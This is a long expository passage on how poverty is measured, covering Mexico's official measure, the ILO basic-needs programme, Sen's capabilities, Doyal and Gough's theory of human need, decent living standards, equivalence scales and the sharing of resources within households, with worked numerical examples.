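The World Bank's own version, the Multidimensional Poverty Measure, combines income, measured against the $3.00 line, with education and basic infrastructure. Lara Ibarra, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) present the latest edition, which covers 100 economies. Each of the three dimensions has a third of the weight and the cut-off is one-third, so anyone under $3.00 automatically counts as poor, and people above that line can count as poor if they lack schooling or services.

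Under a 2004 social development law, Mexico's official poverty measure combines an income line, based on the cost of food and other basic goods, with six social rights: education, health care, social security, decent housing, basic household services and food. A person is poor if their income is below the line and they lack at least one of the six. They are extremely poor if their income would not cover even the food basket and they lack at least three. The measure classes people with only one kind of problem separately, as vulnerable through either low income or social deprivation.

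This avoids part of Ravallion's objection. The measure does not require putting a peso value on a clinic, and it counts the rights equally because the law guarantees them all. But a street trader who earns slightly more than the line is not officially poor, even with no health care, no social security and no running water at home.

Until 2025 the National Council for the Evaluation of Social Development Policy (CONEVAL), which had technical independence from the government, designed Mexico's poverty measure and published the results. Congress abolished it under a constitutional reform passed in late 2024, and in 2025 its work went to the national statistics institute, INEGI, which published the poverty figures for 2024 that August. INEGI is autonomous under the constitution, so poverty measurement did not pass to a ministry. But Mexico lost a check on the data, because INEGI now both runs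 the survey and calculates the poverty rate from it. In 2016 CONEVAL had publicly objected when INEGI changed how it collected incomes, because reported incomes jumped and the new figures were no longer comparable with the old.

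## Basic needs: the 1976 programme and the theory of universal needs

Mexico took its list of social rights from a law, and the global MPI can include only things that household surveys record. Neither list explains why people need these particular things. The basic-needs approach begins with that question. It was influential for a few years in the 1970s, when international agencies tried to plan whole economies around it. In 1991 the philosopher Len Doyal and the political economist Ian Gough gave it the theory the planners had lacked.

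### A target for the year 2000

From 1969 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, sent missions to countries such as Colombia and Kenya to look for ways to create jobs. According to *First Things First* (Streeten, Burki and colleagues, 1981), the missions learned that very poor people were rarely unemployed, because nobody survives without work unless someone else supports them. They worked long hours as street traders, carpenters or rubbish collectors and earned very little. Income per head in developing countries outside China grew by 3% a year between 1950 and 1975, but the gains often did not reach the poorest people.

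In June 1976 the ILO held a World Employment Conference in Geneva. According to the Overseas Development Institute's briefing paper *Basic Needs* (1978), 121 countries sent delegations of government officials, employers and workers. The delegates adopted a declaration that made basic needs a priority for national development plans. Basic needs included a family's own consumption (adequate food, shelter and clothing, with some furniture and household equipment) and services for the whole community, such as safe water, sanitation, public transport, health care and schools. The delegates also wanted people to take part in decisions that affected them, through organisations of their own choice. They called basic needs "country-specific and dynamic" and refused to equate them with the minimum for subsistence.

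In their report for the conference, the ILO's staff had already proposed a planning target of meeting the needs of the poorest 20% in each country by 2000. Emmerij, who had directed the ILO's employment programme, describes the method in *The Basic Needs Development Strategy* (2010). The ILO's planners began with what the poorest fifth would need in 2000, worked out how large the economy would have to be for them to get it, and derived the growth rate from that, whereas planners usually chose a growth rate and projected it forwards.

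Suppose basic needs cost 250 a year per person and the poorest fifth receive 5% of national income. Their average income is then a quarter of the national average, so the national average has to reach 1,000 before they can afford the basics. If their share rises to 8%, a national average of 625 is enough.

Without redistribution, the growth required in most countries was well over 8% a year for 25 years, which few countries had ever managed. Even 8% would make an economy nearly seven times as large. If governments directed part of each year's additional income to the poor, 6% a year would be enough, making the economy a little over four times as large. That was still demanding, and the redistribution had to be substantial. Streeten and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which a poor country invested 2% of its national income every year for 25 years in capital for the poor. After 40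 years, the poorest 40% were consuming only 23% more than they otherwise would have.

A government could pursue the target by raising incomes or by supplying the goods itself. ODI points out that if it only raises incomes, a basic-needs policy becomes a minimum-income policy, and the minimum has to be high enough that people choose to buy everything on the list. That income is likely to be much more than the list costs. Rowntree's families in secondary poverty, for example, could have afforded his budget but spent some of the money on other things. Most supporters of basic needs therefore wanted governments to subsidise or supply some goods directly.

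### The argument at the World Bank

The World Bank's president, Robert McNamara, took up the idea, and between 1978 and 1980 a team coordinated by the economist Paul Streeten studied how to apply it. Streeten and colleagues argued that meeting basic needs is a better aim than reducing inequality because it matters more morally and it is easier to tell when a government has succeeded. People can see whether girls are in school or children are malnourished, but they disagree about how much inequality is too much. Streeten and colleagues also expected voters and donors to give more willingly for a hungry child than for a growth target.

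Their evidence that poor countries could meet basic needs came partly from Sri Lanka, where life expectancy had reached 69 years when income per head was only $200 a year. Its income had also grown faster than the average for six other South Asian countries. One country's record cannot show whether meeting basic needs slows growth, and they admitted that the Bank's studies had not shown this conclusively either. They were more confident that education, health and nutrition make workers more productive, in which case some of the spending pays for itself.

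They estimated that redirecting 2 to 3% of the world's income each year would be enough to end poverty by 2000. But three-quarters of the poor lived in very poor countries, where the annual cost came to about 15% of national income. The programme therefore depended heavily on money from abroad.

They also found that the order in which governments meet needs matters. Extra food does little for people whose illnesses stop them absorbing it. Piped water without drains can spread disease, because standing water attracts insects. A list with a separate score for each item, such as the MPI, does not show these connections.

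Streeten and colleagues set out several answers to the question of who should decide what people need. Scientists could specify quantities of food and water, as Rowntree's physiologists had. Consumers could decide by spending their own money, or public authorities could guide them. People could also work out their needs together, as the 1976 declaration implied. ODI complained that supporters of participation had not explained how it would work, "apart from some rather naive references to Chinese experience". The Minimum Income Standard groups later showed one way of doing it, though in a rich country and for a budget that nobody was obliged to fund.

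### Why governments moved on

Many governments of poorer countries distrusted the programme from the start. They suspected that rich countries would use it to interfere in their politics, confine them to outdated technology and avoid talking about debt, aid and commodity prices. At the time, these governments were campaigning for a New International Economic Order, changes to trade and finance that would reduce inequality between countries. *Highlighting inequalities in the histories of human rights* says the World Bank's focus on inequality within countries potentially conflicted with that campaign. Galtung (1978), in *The New International Economic Order and the Basic Need Approaches*, also saw a political conflict taking shape between the proposed order and basic needs approaches.

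These governments had some reason to be suspicious, because ODI expected rich countries to find basic needs useful for delaying negotiations. Streeten and colleagues report the fear that rich countries would use the approach as a "cop-out" from their commitments. But a government that says foreigners have no business asking about its poorest citizens may also be protecting itself. Redistributing land and income threatens the people who hold most of both, and those people are often close to the government.

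Emmerij remembers the 1976 conference as enthusiastic, except for the American delegation and some employers. ODI, writing two years later, mentions reservations at the conference and describes the governments of developing countries as "circumspect". ODI's account is probably more reliable, since Emmerij had run the programme.

After Jimmy Carter became president in 1977, the US aid agency began promoting basic needs. In Emmerij's account, the debt crisis of the 1980s pushed the programme aside, and governments and lenders turned to market-led policies that left little room for the state to plan production. Specific targets such as universal primary schooling survived, and the UN later generalised them in its Millennium Development Goals. Emmerij regrets that nobody still calculated how large an economy would have to be to meet these targets.

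Mahbub ul Haq, who had commissioned the Bank's studies, was willing to give up the name "basic needs", writing in his foreword to Streeten's book, "What needs to be protected is the objective, not the word." In 1990 he launched the UN's Human Development Reports, in which Emmerij sees basic needs returning in disguise. But the reports drew on a different theory, Sen's, whose supporters accused the basic-needs planners of counting goods instead of looking at people's lives. The charge fits the approach Streeten and colleagues call "count, cost, and deliver", in which officials count the deprived, price the missing goods and send them out.

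### Absolute needs, relative goods

Sen's argument for looking beyond goods also answered Townsend, who held that no need is absolute because necessities change with society. *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (Sen 1983) uses the example of a bicycle, a good that provides transport. It gives most people the ability to get around, but someone with a disability may own one and be no more mobile than before. Sen calls what a person is actually able to do or be a capability, and argues that living standards consist of capabilities. He also rejects happiness as the measure, because a cheerful person who cannot leave the house still has a low standard of living in that respect.

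This lets Sen treat poverty as absolute in capabilities and often relative in goods. He takes an example from the economist Theo Cooper, who suggested that children in Western Europe might be unable to follow their school programme without a television at home. A child in Tanzania could follow lessons without one. If Cooper was right, the British child and the Tanzanian child had the same need for education, but the British child needed more goods to meet it. A British child without a television would be deprived in absolute terms, because the child could not learn what the school was teaching.

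Townsend's surveys can be read in the same way. If people need to be able to take part in the life of their society, a poverty line should rise as the society gets richer, because taking part usually costs more. But the line need not fall when everyone becomes poorer. During the Dutch famine of 1944–45, hunger was so widespread that comparing the poorest with everyone else could have missed much of it. On Sen's account, poverty rose sharply, because people still needed as much food as before.

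The same goods can also benefit people in the same country to different degrees. Sen notes that Kerala had the lowest average calorie intake of any Indian state and the highest longevity. He attributes this partly to better medical services and a more even distribution of food, and partly to people in Kerala being smaller on average than, for example, Punjabis.

His view also changed what he expected of a poverty measure. If the line is 100 and someone on 105 gives 10 to someone on 60, the total shortfall drops from 40 to 35, since one person is now 30 short and the other 5, but two people are below the line instead of one. In 1976 Sen had supported the principle that such a transfer must reduce measured poverty. He now argued that if the line marks the income at which people can appear in public without shame, falling below it is a real loss, and the transfer no longer obviously reduces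 poverty.

Townsend replied in 1985 that society shapes even the need for food, because it determines how hard people have to work and what they are expected to offer a guest. The disagreement is partly about words, because Sen could treat the food a labourer requires as another good that varies while the need to be nourished stays the same.

It is less clear that Sen's argument defeats the basic-needs approach. *Conceptualising Capabilities and Dimensions of Advantage as Needs* (2020) calls his picture of needs a caricature, because freedoms and the valuable ends of people's lives can be needs, and basic-needs theory already included them. The 1976 declaration supports this reply, since it covered participation, dignity and freely chosen work. But Sen's criticism does apply to the planners' growth targets, which were about production. In his lecture, Sen named capabilities such as being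 nourished and avoiding shame, but he offered no procedure for deciding which capabilities belong on a list or how much of each is enough.

### From avoiding harm to a list of needs

Doyal and Gough (1991), in *A theory of human need*, try to derive such a list by asking what every person must have to avoid serious harm. Their argument has roughly four steps.

1. People want different things from life, but a nun, a farmer and a trade unionist all have to take part in some form of social life to pursue their aims. Someone is seriously harmed when they cannot. Doyal and Gough (1991), in *Physical Health and Autonomy*, define serious harm as the "fundamental and sustained impairment of social participation".
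2. Taking part requires physical health and autonomy. Autonomy here means being able to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. People lose it through severe mental illness, through not understanding their own society, or through having no opportunities to act. Health and autonomy are therefore the two basic needs, whatever a person's culture.
3. Certain things protect health and autonomy everywhere. Doyal and Gough call these intermediate needs and list eleven: adequate food and water, protective housing, safe work, a safe physical environment, health care, security in childhood, close relationships with others, physical security, economic security, education, and safe birth control and childbearing.
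4. The particular goods, services and practices that meet these needs, called satisfiers, vary from place to place. Rice and maize can both provide adequate food.

In the third step, something goes on the list only if it contributes to health and autonomy in every culture. Gough excludes sexual relationships because some people live healthy and autonomous lives without them. Majority opinion does not count, so a television can only be a local satisfier, even if nearly everyone in a country calls it a necessity.

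The first step is the most open to question. A hermit may have chosen not to take part in society, and it seems odd to call that a serious harm. Doyal and Gough could answer that the hermit still learned language, skills and beliefs from other people, and that choosing to withdraw is different from being unable to take part. This seems reasonable, and few hermits would be better off sick or unable to make choices.

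Doyal and Gough base the right to these things on duty, because universal need does not by itself create a right. If a society expects its members to work, obey its laws and care for their children, it has to accept that they are entitled to whatever they need to do so. They think people are entitled to the optimal satisfaction of their basic needs, which goes well beyond survival.

The international poverty line has no comparable argument behind it, and the MPI's weights have only a thin one. *Lists and Thresholds* (Gough, 2003) compares the theory with the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of central capabilities, which is broader and includes play and living with concern for other species. Both aim to defend interests that all people share. Nussbaum's list gives a fuller picture of a good life, but people with very different ideas of a good life may find it easier to accept a shorter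 list derived from avoiding harm.

### How much housing is enough?

Doyal and Gough set the threshold for each intermediate need at the *minimum optimorum* ("the least of the best"), the smallest amount that produces the best attainable level of health and autonomy.

Shelter is one example. The universal need is for health and autonomy, and protective housing helps secure them. Researchers would first ask which features of a house matter everywhere. It has to keep out extreme heat, cold, rain, and disease-carrying animals and insects, provide clean water and sanitation, and not be badly overcrowded. Thick earth walls might do this well in the high Andes, but a raised timber house with open sides would be better in a hot river delta, and a building that suits one place could be dangerous in the other.

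They would then look for the amount. The figures below are invented.

| Floor space per person | Days of illness a year | Children able to finish their schoolwork |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m² | 20 | 40% |
| 6 m² | 14 | 50% |
| 8 m² | 10 | 60% |
| 10 m² | 8 | 70% |
| 12 m² | 8 | 80% |
| 14 m² | 8 | 80% |

Illness stops falling once space reaches 10 square metres, but children continue to benefit up to 12. The threshold is 12 because autonomy counts as well as health. Casal thinks needs have this kind of stopping point and income does not, and Townsend hoped to find one in his deprivation scores.

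Real evidence is rarely this clear. Extra space may bring benefits that shrink but never reach zero, so researchers would have to decide which benefits are too small to matter. Crowded families are usually poor in other ways too, so it is hard to tell how much of their illness is due to crowding.

The theory also has two levels of optimum. At the lower level, people are healthy and capable enough to choose among the activities their own society offers. At the higher level, which Doyal and Gough call the critical optimum, people can also question their society's rules, learn how others live and try to change things. Neither level has a numerical threshold, so Doyal and Gough suggest using the best performance of any country, which in 1991 was mostly Sweden's, as a practical guide. This standard is achievable, though not necessarily by a poor country, and it could rise if another country did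 better.

### Needs without a ladder

The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef, working with Antonio Elizalde and Martín Hopenhayn, developed another universal list in the 1980s for use in Latin American communities. It names nine needs: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom. Food and shelter are not on it, because Max-Neef counts them as satisfiers of the need for subsistence.

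Max-Neef also rejected the ranking of needs, although he accepted that subsistence comes first when life is at risk. Otherwise he thought people pursue all nine needs at once. He wrote of "poverties" in the plural, so a well-fed family cut off from its neighbours would have a poverty of affection or participation. Emmerij traces basic needs partly to the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who ranked needs from bodily requirements up to self-fulfilment, and describes the 1976 programme as roughly the lowest level of Maslow's ranking. Under that ranking, an agency can deal with food first and leave the rest until later.

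This changes how one judges a programme, because a satisfier, as Max-Neef observed, may serve several needs or damage some while serving another. Breastfeeding, for example, gives a baby food, protection and affection. Suppose a city moves families from a crowded settlement to sound new flats 20 kilometres away. The flats meet the need for shelter better, but the move may separate people from relatives, work and the committee that ran their old neighbourhood. A housing indicator would record only the improvement.

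Like Max-Neef, Doyal and Gough hold that one need cannot be traded for another, since extra schooling cannot make up for a lack of clean water. They differ mainly in how they use the list of needs. Max-Neef asked communities to fill in a table of their own satisfiers, including harmful ones, so that they could decide what to change. This is useful for a town meeting, but it gives a statistical office no cut-off and no way to tell whether poverty has fallen. Doyal and Gough wanted indicators for comparing countries, which requires thresholds.

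### Decent living standards and the energy they take

Rao and Min (2017), in *Decent Living Standards*, returned to the ILO planners' question of what material things a society has to provide. They define a universal set of material conditions for basic wellbeing, give each an indicator and a quantity, and let societies adapt the details to local customs. The standard covers food, housing, clothing, health care, schooling, transport and the means to communicate and meet other people. It draws on both basic needs and the capability approach, two approaches whose supporters have argued with each other for decades.

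*About Decent Living Standards* (2018), from IIASA, the research institute near Vienna where the standard was developed, explains that the requirements apply to households, communities and whole countries. A family can own a stove, for example, but cannot build its own clinic or road. The institute says the MPI poorly measures deprivation in the means that make wellbeing possible.

This standard returns to listing goods, which Sen had warned against, because nobody can calculate how much steel or electricity it takes to "avoid shame". Once the standard specifies floor space, a refrigerator and a certain amount of travel, engineers can estimate the energy needed to build and run them, and so assess whether ending poverty is compatible with limiting climate change.

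In 2020 Joel Millward-Hopkins and colleagues made such an estimate for the whole world in 2050. They allowed each person 15 square metres of living space and 50 litres of clean water a day, with a phone for everyone over ten and a laptop for each household. Meeting this standard would take about 15 gigajoules of energy per person a year, compared with a world average of around 55 today. Total consumption could therefore fall to its 1960s level, even with about three times as many people. In 2024 Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan reached a broadly similar result, calculating that decent living standards for 8.5 billion people would take about 30% of the energy and materials the world now uses.

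These estimates show that the goods themselves are not the obstacle, but they offer much less guidance on how to deliver them. The 15-gigajoule figure assumes that buildings and vehicles everywhere are very efficient and that hardly anyone uses much more than the minimum. In a later paper, Millward-Hopkins found that inequality could double the energy needed to secure decent living for everyone. A sufficientarian who accepts Frankfurt's view that inequality above the threshold does not matter in itself would still have a reason to limit it if energy were scarce.

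The thresholds behind such totals are also less settled than they look. Rao and Min set the minimum for housing at about 10 square metres per person, while Millward-Hopkins and colleagues used 15. Both are defensible, and the choice affects how much concrete and heating is needed. Like the ILO's planners, anyone using these figures should know how much of the total is based on evidence about health and how much on a judgement about comfort.

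### Is autonomy a Western value?

Critics often object that Doyal and Gough present the values of liberal Western societies as universal needs. Many people live in communities that prize obedience, family duty or religious authority, and may see individual choice as less important or even harmful. If so, a theory that counts a lack of autonomy as serious harm would class whole ways of life as deprived.

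Gough replies that autonomy in the theory means the ability to form aims and act on them, not independence from other people or putting oneself first. A daughter who decides to care for her parents because she believes it is right is acting autonomously. A society that values duty also needs members who can understand their duties and carry them out. Gough adds that every major theory of needs includes some need for autonomy, although most of those theories come from the same few countries, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

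Some better evidence comes from a 2003 study in which the psychologist Valery Chirkov and colleagues asked university students in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States whether they followed their culture's practices because they endorsed them or because they felt pressed to. In all four countries, students who endorsed what they did reported greater wellbeing, whether the practices were individualist or favoured the group. But university students do not represent humanity as a whole, and a correlation with wellbeing does not show that people without autonomy suffer serious harm.

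The reply works better for the lower optimum than for the critical one. Suppose a woman lives in a village where wives need permission to leave the house. If the rule stops her from seeing a doctor or speaking at a meeting that decides on her water supply, almost anyone would say that her health and her ability to take part are at risk. If she can do these things and accepts the rule, whether she is deprived depends on whether she had a real chance to question it. Doyal and Gough think that chance matters, though many of her neighbours might disagree. Their position does not take her acceptance as proof that she has enough, so it allows for adaptive preferences, a problem that surveys of necessities cannot solve. But it requires someone outside the village to judge how freely she accepted the rule.

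### Who decides in the end

In Doyal and Gough's theory, experts establish what health requires and find the threshold, but policy should come from a discussion in which experts and residents can correct each other. Doctors, engineers and social scientists know things that residents may not, such as which fumes damage the lungs, while residents know how they cook, where children sleep and why a previous scheme failed. The list of needs stays open to revision as knowledge improves. A loud local group could pass off its interests as everyone's needs if experts were left out, and officials could impose a satisfier that nobody uses if residents were.

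In the housing example, an engineer might recommend a sealed concrete house with an indoor gas cooker. The women who will live there might point out that they cook in a shared courtyard, where they also look after each other's children. A clean stove in the courtyard would provide the clean air the engineer wants and let the women keep cooking there. Cases like this are easy because the two sides agree about the need and disagree only about the satisfier.

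The theory is harder to apply when the evidence and residents' preferences support different thresholds. Suppose the evidence supports 12 square metres per person, but residents would prefer 9 with a shorter journey to work. In the theory, housing and economic security are separate needs, and neither can replace the other. A government with enough money can provide both, but one without it has to choose. Doyal and Gough can require that the discussion be informed and open, but they have no formula for settling it. ODI similarly found in 1978 that supporters of basic needs had criticised markets and cost-benefit analysis without devising another way to set priorities.

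## Household size, sharing and whose welfare is measured

Individual people, not households, are malnourished or unable to read, and Doyal and Gough's theory is about what each person needs. But statisticians usually have only a total for the household, which they adjust for household size before assuming that everyone in it lives equally well.

Suppose a couple with two young children has an income of 42,000 a year and a pensioner living alone has 15,000. Dividing the family's income by four gives 10,500 per person, which makes the family look poorer than the pensioner. This probably overstates the family's needs, because four people don't need four kitchens and a small child eats less than an adult. Statisticians therefore use an equivalence scale, which treats the family as fewer than four people. The OECD-modified scale, which Eurostat uses, gives the first adult a weight of 1, each further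 adult 0.5 and each young child 0.3. The square-root scale divides income by the square root of the household's size.

| Method | Divide the family's income by | Family's adjusted income | Pensioner's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per person | 4 | 10,500 | 15,000 |
| OECD-modified | 1 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 2.1 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| Square root | √4 = 2 | 21,000 | 15,000 |

The adjusted figure is meant to be the income on which someone living alone would be as well off as the family. The pensioner is better off only if the family needs more than 2.8 times as much as one person. An agency with enough money to help only one household would choose the family under the per-person rule and the pensioner under either of the other two rules.

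Jolliffe and Tetteh-Baah (2022), in *Identifying the Poor*, give a general formula for a household of A adults and C children:

needs = (A + pC)^h

Here p is the cost of a child relative to an adult, and h measures how fast needs rise with household size. The per-person rule sets both to 1, so it allows for no savings from living together. The square-root scale sets p to 1 and h to 0.5. If p is 0.6 and h is 0.8, the family counts as about 2.5 people and its adjusted income is about 16,600, only slightly above the pensioner's.

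### Where the weights come from

One way to estimate an equivalence scale relies on Engel's law, that the share of spending on food falls as people get richer. Analysts using this method assume that two households with the same food share are equally well off, whatever their size. Suppose a childless couple spends 24,000 a year, of which 7,200 (30%) goes on food. They have a child who costs exactly 6,000 a year, including 4,000 for food, and their income rises by 6,000. The parents live just as before, but the household now spends 11,200 out of 30,000 on food, or 37%. An analyst using Engel's method would conclude that they had become poorer and needed more money. The method therefore tends to overstate the cost of children.

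In the 1940s the economist Erwin Rothbarth suggested estimating the cost of a child from the parents' spending on things only adults consume, such as alcohol or adult clothing. If the parents spend as much on these as they did before the child, the analyst concludes that their extra income has covered the child's cost. This method can understate the cost of children. A family trip to the cinema now takes three tickets, so the parents may stay at home with a bottle of wine instead, and their spending on adult goods then makes them look better off than they are. The method also measures only the parents' living standard.

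Experts can set the weights by judgement instead. Nutritional estimates suggest that a child under ten needs about 70% as much food as an adult, but the figure for clothes or bus fares may be quite different. Researchers often use 60% for all needs together. The OECD weights are also round numbers set by judgement.

Spending surveys show how childless couples and families with two children divide their money, but not how much the family would need to be as well off as the couple. One analyst may think the family needs 1.4 times as much and another 1.8 times, yet both can predict exactly the same purchases. Estimating the figure from spending data therefore requires an assumption about welfare. Engel's method assumes that households spending the same share of their budget on food are equally well off, and Rothbarth's assumes this of households spending the same amount on adult goods.

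In *Economies of Scale*, the economists Angus Deaton and Christina Paxson report that larger households spent less per head on food than smaller ones with the same total spending per head. They found this in the United States, Britain and France, and also in much poorer places such as Pakistan. The pattern is hard to explain, because households that save by sharing a home should have more left over for food. This is a good reason not to rely on food spending alone to measure how much people save by living together.

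### Who becomes poor when the scale changes

Children tend to live in large households, while many older people, at least in rich countries, live alone or as a couple. A scale that allows little for sharing therefore counts more children as poor, and one that allows a lot shifts measured poverty towards older people.

Surveys in poor countries generally find that larger families are poorer, and this finding has influenced both research and policy. In the 1990s, Lanjouw and Ravallion showed that the link disappeared in Pakistan when they divided household spending by household size raised to the power h, with h set at about 0.6, instead of by household size itself. Suppose a couple spends 7.00 a day and a family of eight spends 16.00. The couple spends 3.50 per person and the family 2.00, so the family is much poorer. With h at 0.6, both households come to about 4.60, and with h at 0.5, the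 larger family is better off.

A modified version of the food-share method also gave an h of about 0.6, which would suggest that large families looked poor mostly because the calculation divided by the number of people. But some measures of children's nutrition implied a value closer to 1. Severe stunting (being very short for one's age) rose faster with household size than the food-share estimate implied. Lanjouw and Ravallion thought the choice of h might depend on how much weight to give children's welfare relative to adults'. That seems right, since a large family could save on rent and fuel while its youngest members still got too little to eat.

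The World Bank measures extreme poverty by income or consumption per person, partly because the method is simple. Jolliffe and Tetteh-Baah tested the square-root scale, which divides a household's total by the square root of its size, on surveys from 162 countries that covered 98% of people in extreme poverty in 2017. Because this scale gives everyone in a shared household a higher figure, they raised the poverty line from the $1.90 a day used at the time to $4.47, which kept the poverty rate at 11.6%.

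The new scale barely changed regional poverty rates. In Sub-Saharan Africa, for example, the rate fell from 41.2% to 39.0%. But the scale changed the status of 270 million people, equal to 40% of the 683 million poor. Because the total stayed the same, about 135 million people left the count and another 135 million, roughly a fifth of the poor, joined it.

To test which scale better identified the poor, they compared poverty with literacy, schooling, assets, electricity, water and other signs of living standards in eight countries. The square-root measure was more closely linked to these indicators in all 32 comparisons at the $1.90 line and in 25 of 32 at the $3.20 line. This is decent evidence that people save by sharing. However, they had first removed the part of each indicator that varied with household size, which probably favoured the scale that gives size less importance. Their global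 comparison also lacked data on household members' ages, so it could not allow for children needing less.

### Working out who gets what

An equivalence scale adjusts for a household's needs but not for how its members share the money. The OECD-modified scale assigns the same living standard to all four members of the family with 42,000, even if the father spends half the money on himself. Every money-based poverty rate described so far assumes equal sharing. The MPI also gives everyone in a household the same score.

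Few surveys record what each person consumes, because this is expensive and some things, such as a roof, belong to everyone. Economists have therefore tried to infer individual shares from the few goods they can assign to particular people. Many surveys ask separately about men's, women's and children's clothing. Dunbar, Lewbel and Pendakur (2013), in *Children's Resources in Collective Households*, worked out how to use this. If X is the household's total spending and ηᵢ is the share going to group i (men, women or children), the fraction of the whole budget spent on that group's clothing is, in simplified form,

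Wᵢ = ηᵢ × (aᵢ + b × ln(ηᵢX))

The term in brackets is the fraction of the group's own money that it spends on clothing, and this fraction changes as that money grows. When ln(X) rises by 1, Wᵢ changes by b × ηᵢ. Because b is the same for everyone, the three changes are in proportion to the three shares.

Suppose that when a household's spending doubles, the share of its budget spent on men's clothing rises by 0.4 percentage points, on women's by 0.3 and on children's by 0.3. These increases total 1.0 point, so the man has 40% of the resources, the woman 30% and the children 30%, or 15% each if there are two.

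These estimates depend on several assumptions. Each item of clothing must be used by only one person, although siblings often pass clothes down. The shares must not depend on how rich the household is. Most importantly, each person's clothing budget must respond in the same way to extra money. If women's clothing budgets responded twice as strongly as men's and children's, the woman's estimated share would be 18% instead of 30%, with 47% for the man and 35% for the children.

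Dunbar and colleagues found much higher poverty among children than among men in Malawi. Caitlin Brown, Rossella Calvi and Jacob Penglase applied a related method to Bangladesh in *Sharing the Pie* (2021), calculating separate poverty rates for women, men, boys, girls and the elderly. They found that a third of poor individuals lived in families that were not poor. Women, especially older women, and children, especially later-born children, had a significant chance of being poor even when their household's spending per head was above the poverty line.

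### Estimates for 45 countries

*Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Child Poverty in Consumption* (Aminjonov, Bargain and Colacce, 2025) made the first large-scale comparison. It identified expenditure surveys for 126 countries, mostly poor or middle-income, but only 45 had usable, accessible data that separated clothing spending by group. Those surveys covered 2.4 million people.

In households with at least one man, woman and child, each man had an average of 30.6% of the resources, each woman 24.6% and each child 8.3%. (These don't add up to 100% because households contain different numbers of each.) Women got about a fifth less than men. The gap was statistically significant in 23 countries, while in Mexico and Panama women got significantly more. At a line of $3.20 a day in 2011 prices, 18.5% of men and 29.5% of women were poor.

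Children's figures are harder to interpret. The OECD-modified scale implies that each child in a family of two adults and two children should get 14.3% of the total, or 6,000 of the 42,000 in the earlier example. A share of 8.3% looks very low by comparison, but many of these families are larger. The poverty rate also depends heavily on how much a child needs.

| A child's needs as a share of an adult's | Child poverty rate at $3.20 |
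|---|---|
| 100% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 59.8% |
| 45% | 49.5% |
| 30% | 34.6% |

Children were poorer than women even when a child was assumed to need only 30% as much as an adult, which Aminjonov and colleagues regard as an extreme lower bound. The gap closed when the assumed figure was 45% and siblings saved a lot by reusing each other's things. How much they save is poorly known. *The More the Poorer*, by Calvi, Penglase and colleagues, is one of the few studies to estimate sharing and savings together, using data from Bangladesh and Mexico. The gender gap is therefore better established than the exact gap between children and adults.

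*How many children, men, and women are living in poverty globally?* (Jolliffe, Lakner and colleagues, 2026), a set of World Bank slides from May 2026, combines these estimates with an equivalence scale for the whole world. It separates shared consumption, such as housing, from private consumption. It treats the shared part as benefiting everyone in the household and divides the private part among them using estimated shares. It sets the needs of a child under 14 at 60% of an adult's. Its poverty line of $7.50 per adult a day gives the same overall poverty rate, 11%, as a line of $3.00 per person.

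| Group | Poor in 2024, per person | Poor in 2024, new method |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 21% | 15% |
| Women | 9% | 12% |
| Men | 8% | 9% |
| Everyone | 11% | 11% |

The fall in child poverty mostly reflects the allowance for children's lower needs and for sharing. Because the total is fixed, any fall for children means a rise for adults, and women's rate rises more than men's because of the unequal shares. On this count, 74 million more women than men are extremely poor, and more than four-fifths of poor children live in Sub-Saharan Africa. The slides do not show older people separately.

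These are research results, and the Bank still counts per person in its official figures. For countries without estimated shares, Jolliffe and colleagues used a machine-learning model to predict them from 15 national statistics, such as women's income and employment. In tests on countries not used to fit the model, it explained about half of the variation in the gender gap and 70% of the variation in the gap between children and adults. The 45 countries with estimated shares include only two from East Asia and the Pacific, which together have 0.2% of the region's population, so the figures for that region are almost entirely predictions.

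### Undernourished people in households above the line

Weight and height give more direct evidence of how individuals fare. *Most of Africa's Nutritionally Deprived Women and Children are not Found in Poor Households*, a 2019 paper by Brown, Martin Ravallion and Dominique van de Walle, covers 30 African countries. Aminjonov and colleagues summarise it as showing that undernourished children are common at every level of household wealth, partly because nutrition is unequal within households.

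Some undernourished children would live outside the poorest households even if families shared perfectly. Suppose a country has five wealth groups of 100 children each, and the number undernourished is 40 in the poorest group, then 32, 28, 22 and 18 in successively richer groups. The poorest children are more than twice as likely to be undernourished as the richest, yet 100 of the 140 undernourished children are outside the poorest group, and a feeding programme limited to that group would miss them. Illness also causes undernourishment in better-off households, since a child with constant diarrhoea may be underweight in a family with plenty of food.

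Aminjonov and colleagues compared 44 countries and found that wasting (being very thin for one's height) was more common where household poverty was higher, and also where children had a smaller estimated share of household resources. Together the two factors explained about 22% of the variation between countries, compared with 15% for household poverty alone. Among households in seven countries, both were still statistically significant but explained only about 1% of the variation. Estimated shares may therefore help to compare countries, but they are a very poor guide to which children are underfed.

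### Checking the shares against what people consumed

In Bangladesh, researchers have twice checked the clothing method against records of what each person consumed. Bargain, Lacroix and Tiberti (2021) found in *Intrahousehold Resource Allocation and Individual Poverty* that the method predicted average shares reasonably well and came close to the true poverty rates of men, women and children. Their tests usually did not reject the assumption that people's clothing budgets respond alike. Versions based on food did less well.

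*Intrahousehold Allocation of Public and Private Goods and Poverty Measurement* (Palacios-Lopez, Gaddis and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of about 1,000 households. Interviewers tried to question every adult and recorded how much of the previous day's food each person ate, who wore which clothes and who used which rooms. On average, a man consumed 29% of the household's resources, a woman 24% and a child 19%. The shares predicted from ordinary clothing data were 30%, 21% and 20%.

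An error of only three percentage points mattered a great deal for women. In a household spending $10 a day, a 24% share is $2.40 and a 21% share is $2.10, on either side of the $2.15 poverty line the researchers used. The predicted poverty rate for women was more than twice the observed rate. More detailed data on who used which clothes brought the prediction to within about two percentage points of the observed rate. The predictions also missed many households with unusually high or low shares.

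Most surveys, including those behind the estimates for 45 countries, record clothing only in the ordinary way. If the error is similar elsewhere, those estimates overstate women's poverty. But the gender gap in Bangladesh does not depend on the model, because the observed poverty rate was 10% for women and 5% for men. The rate for children was over 25%, although this compares a small child's consumption with the full adult line.

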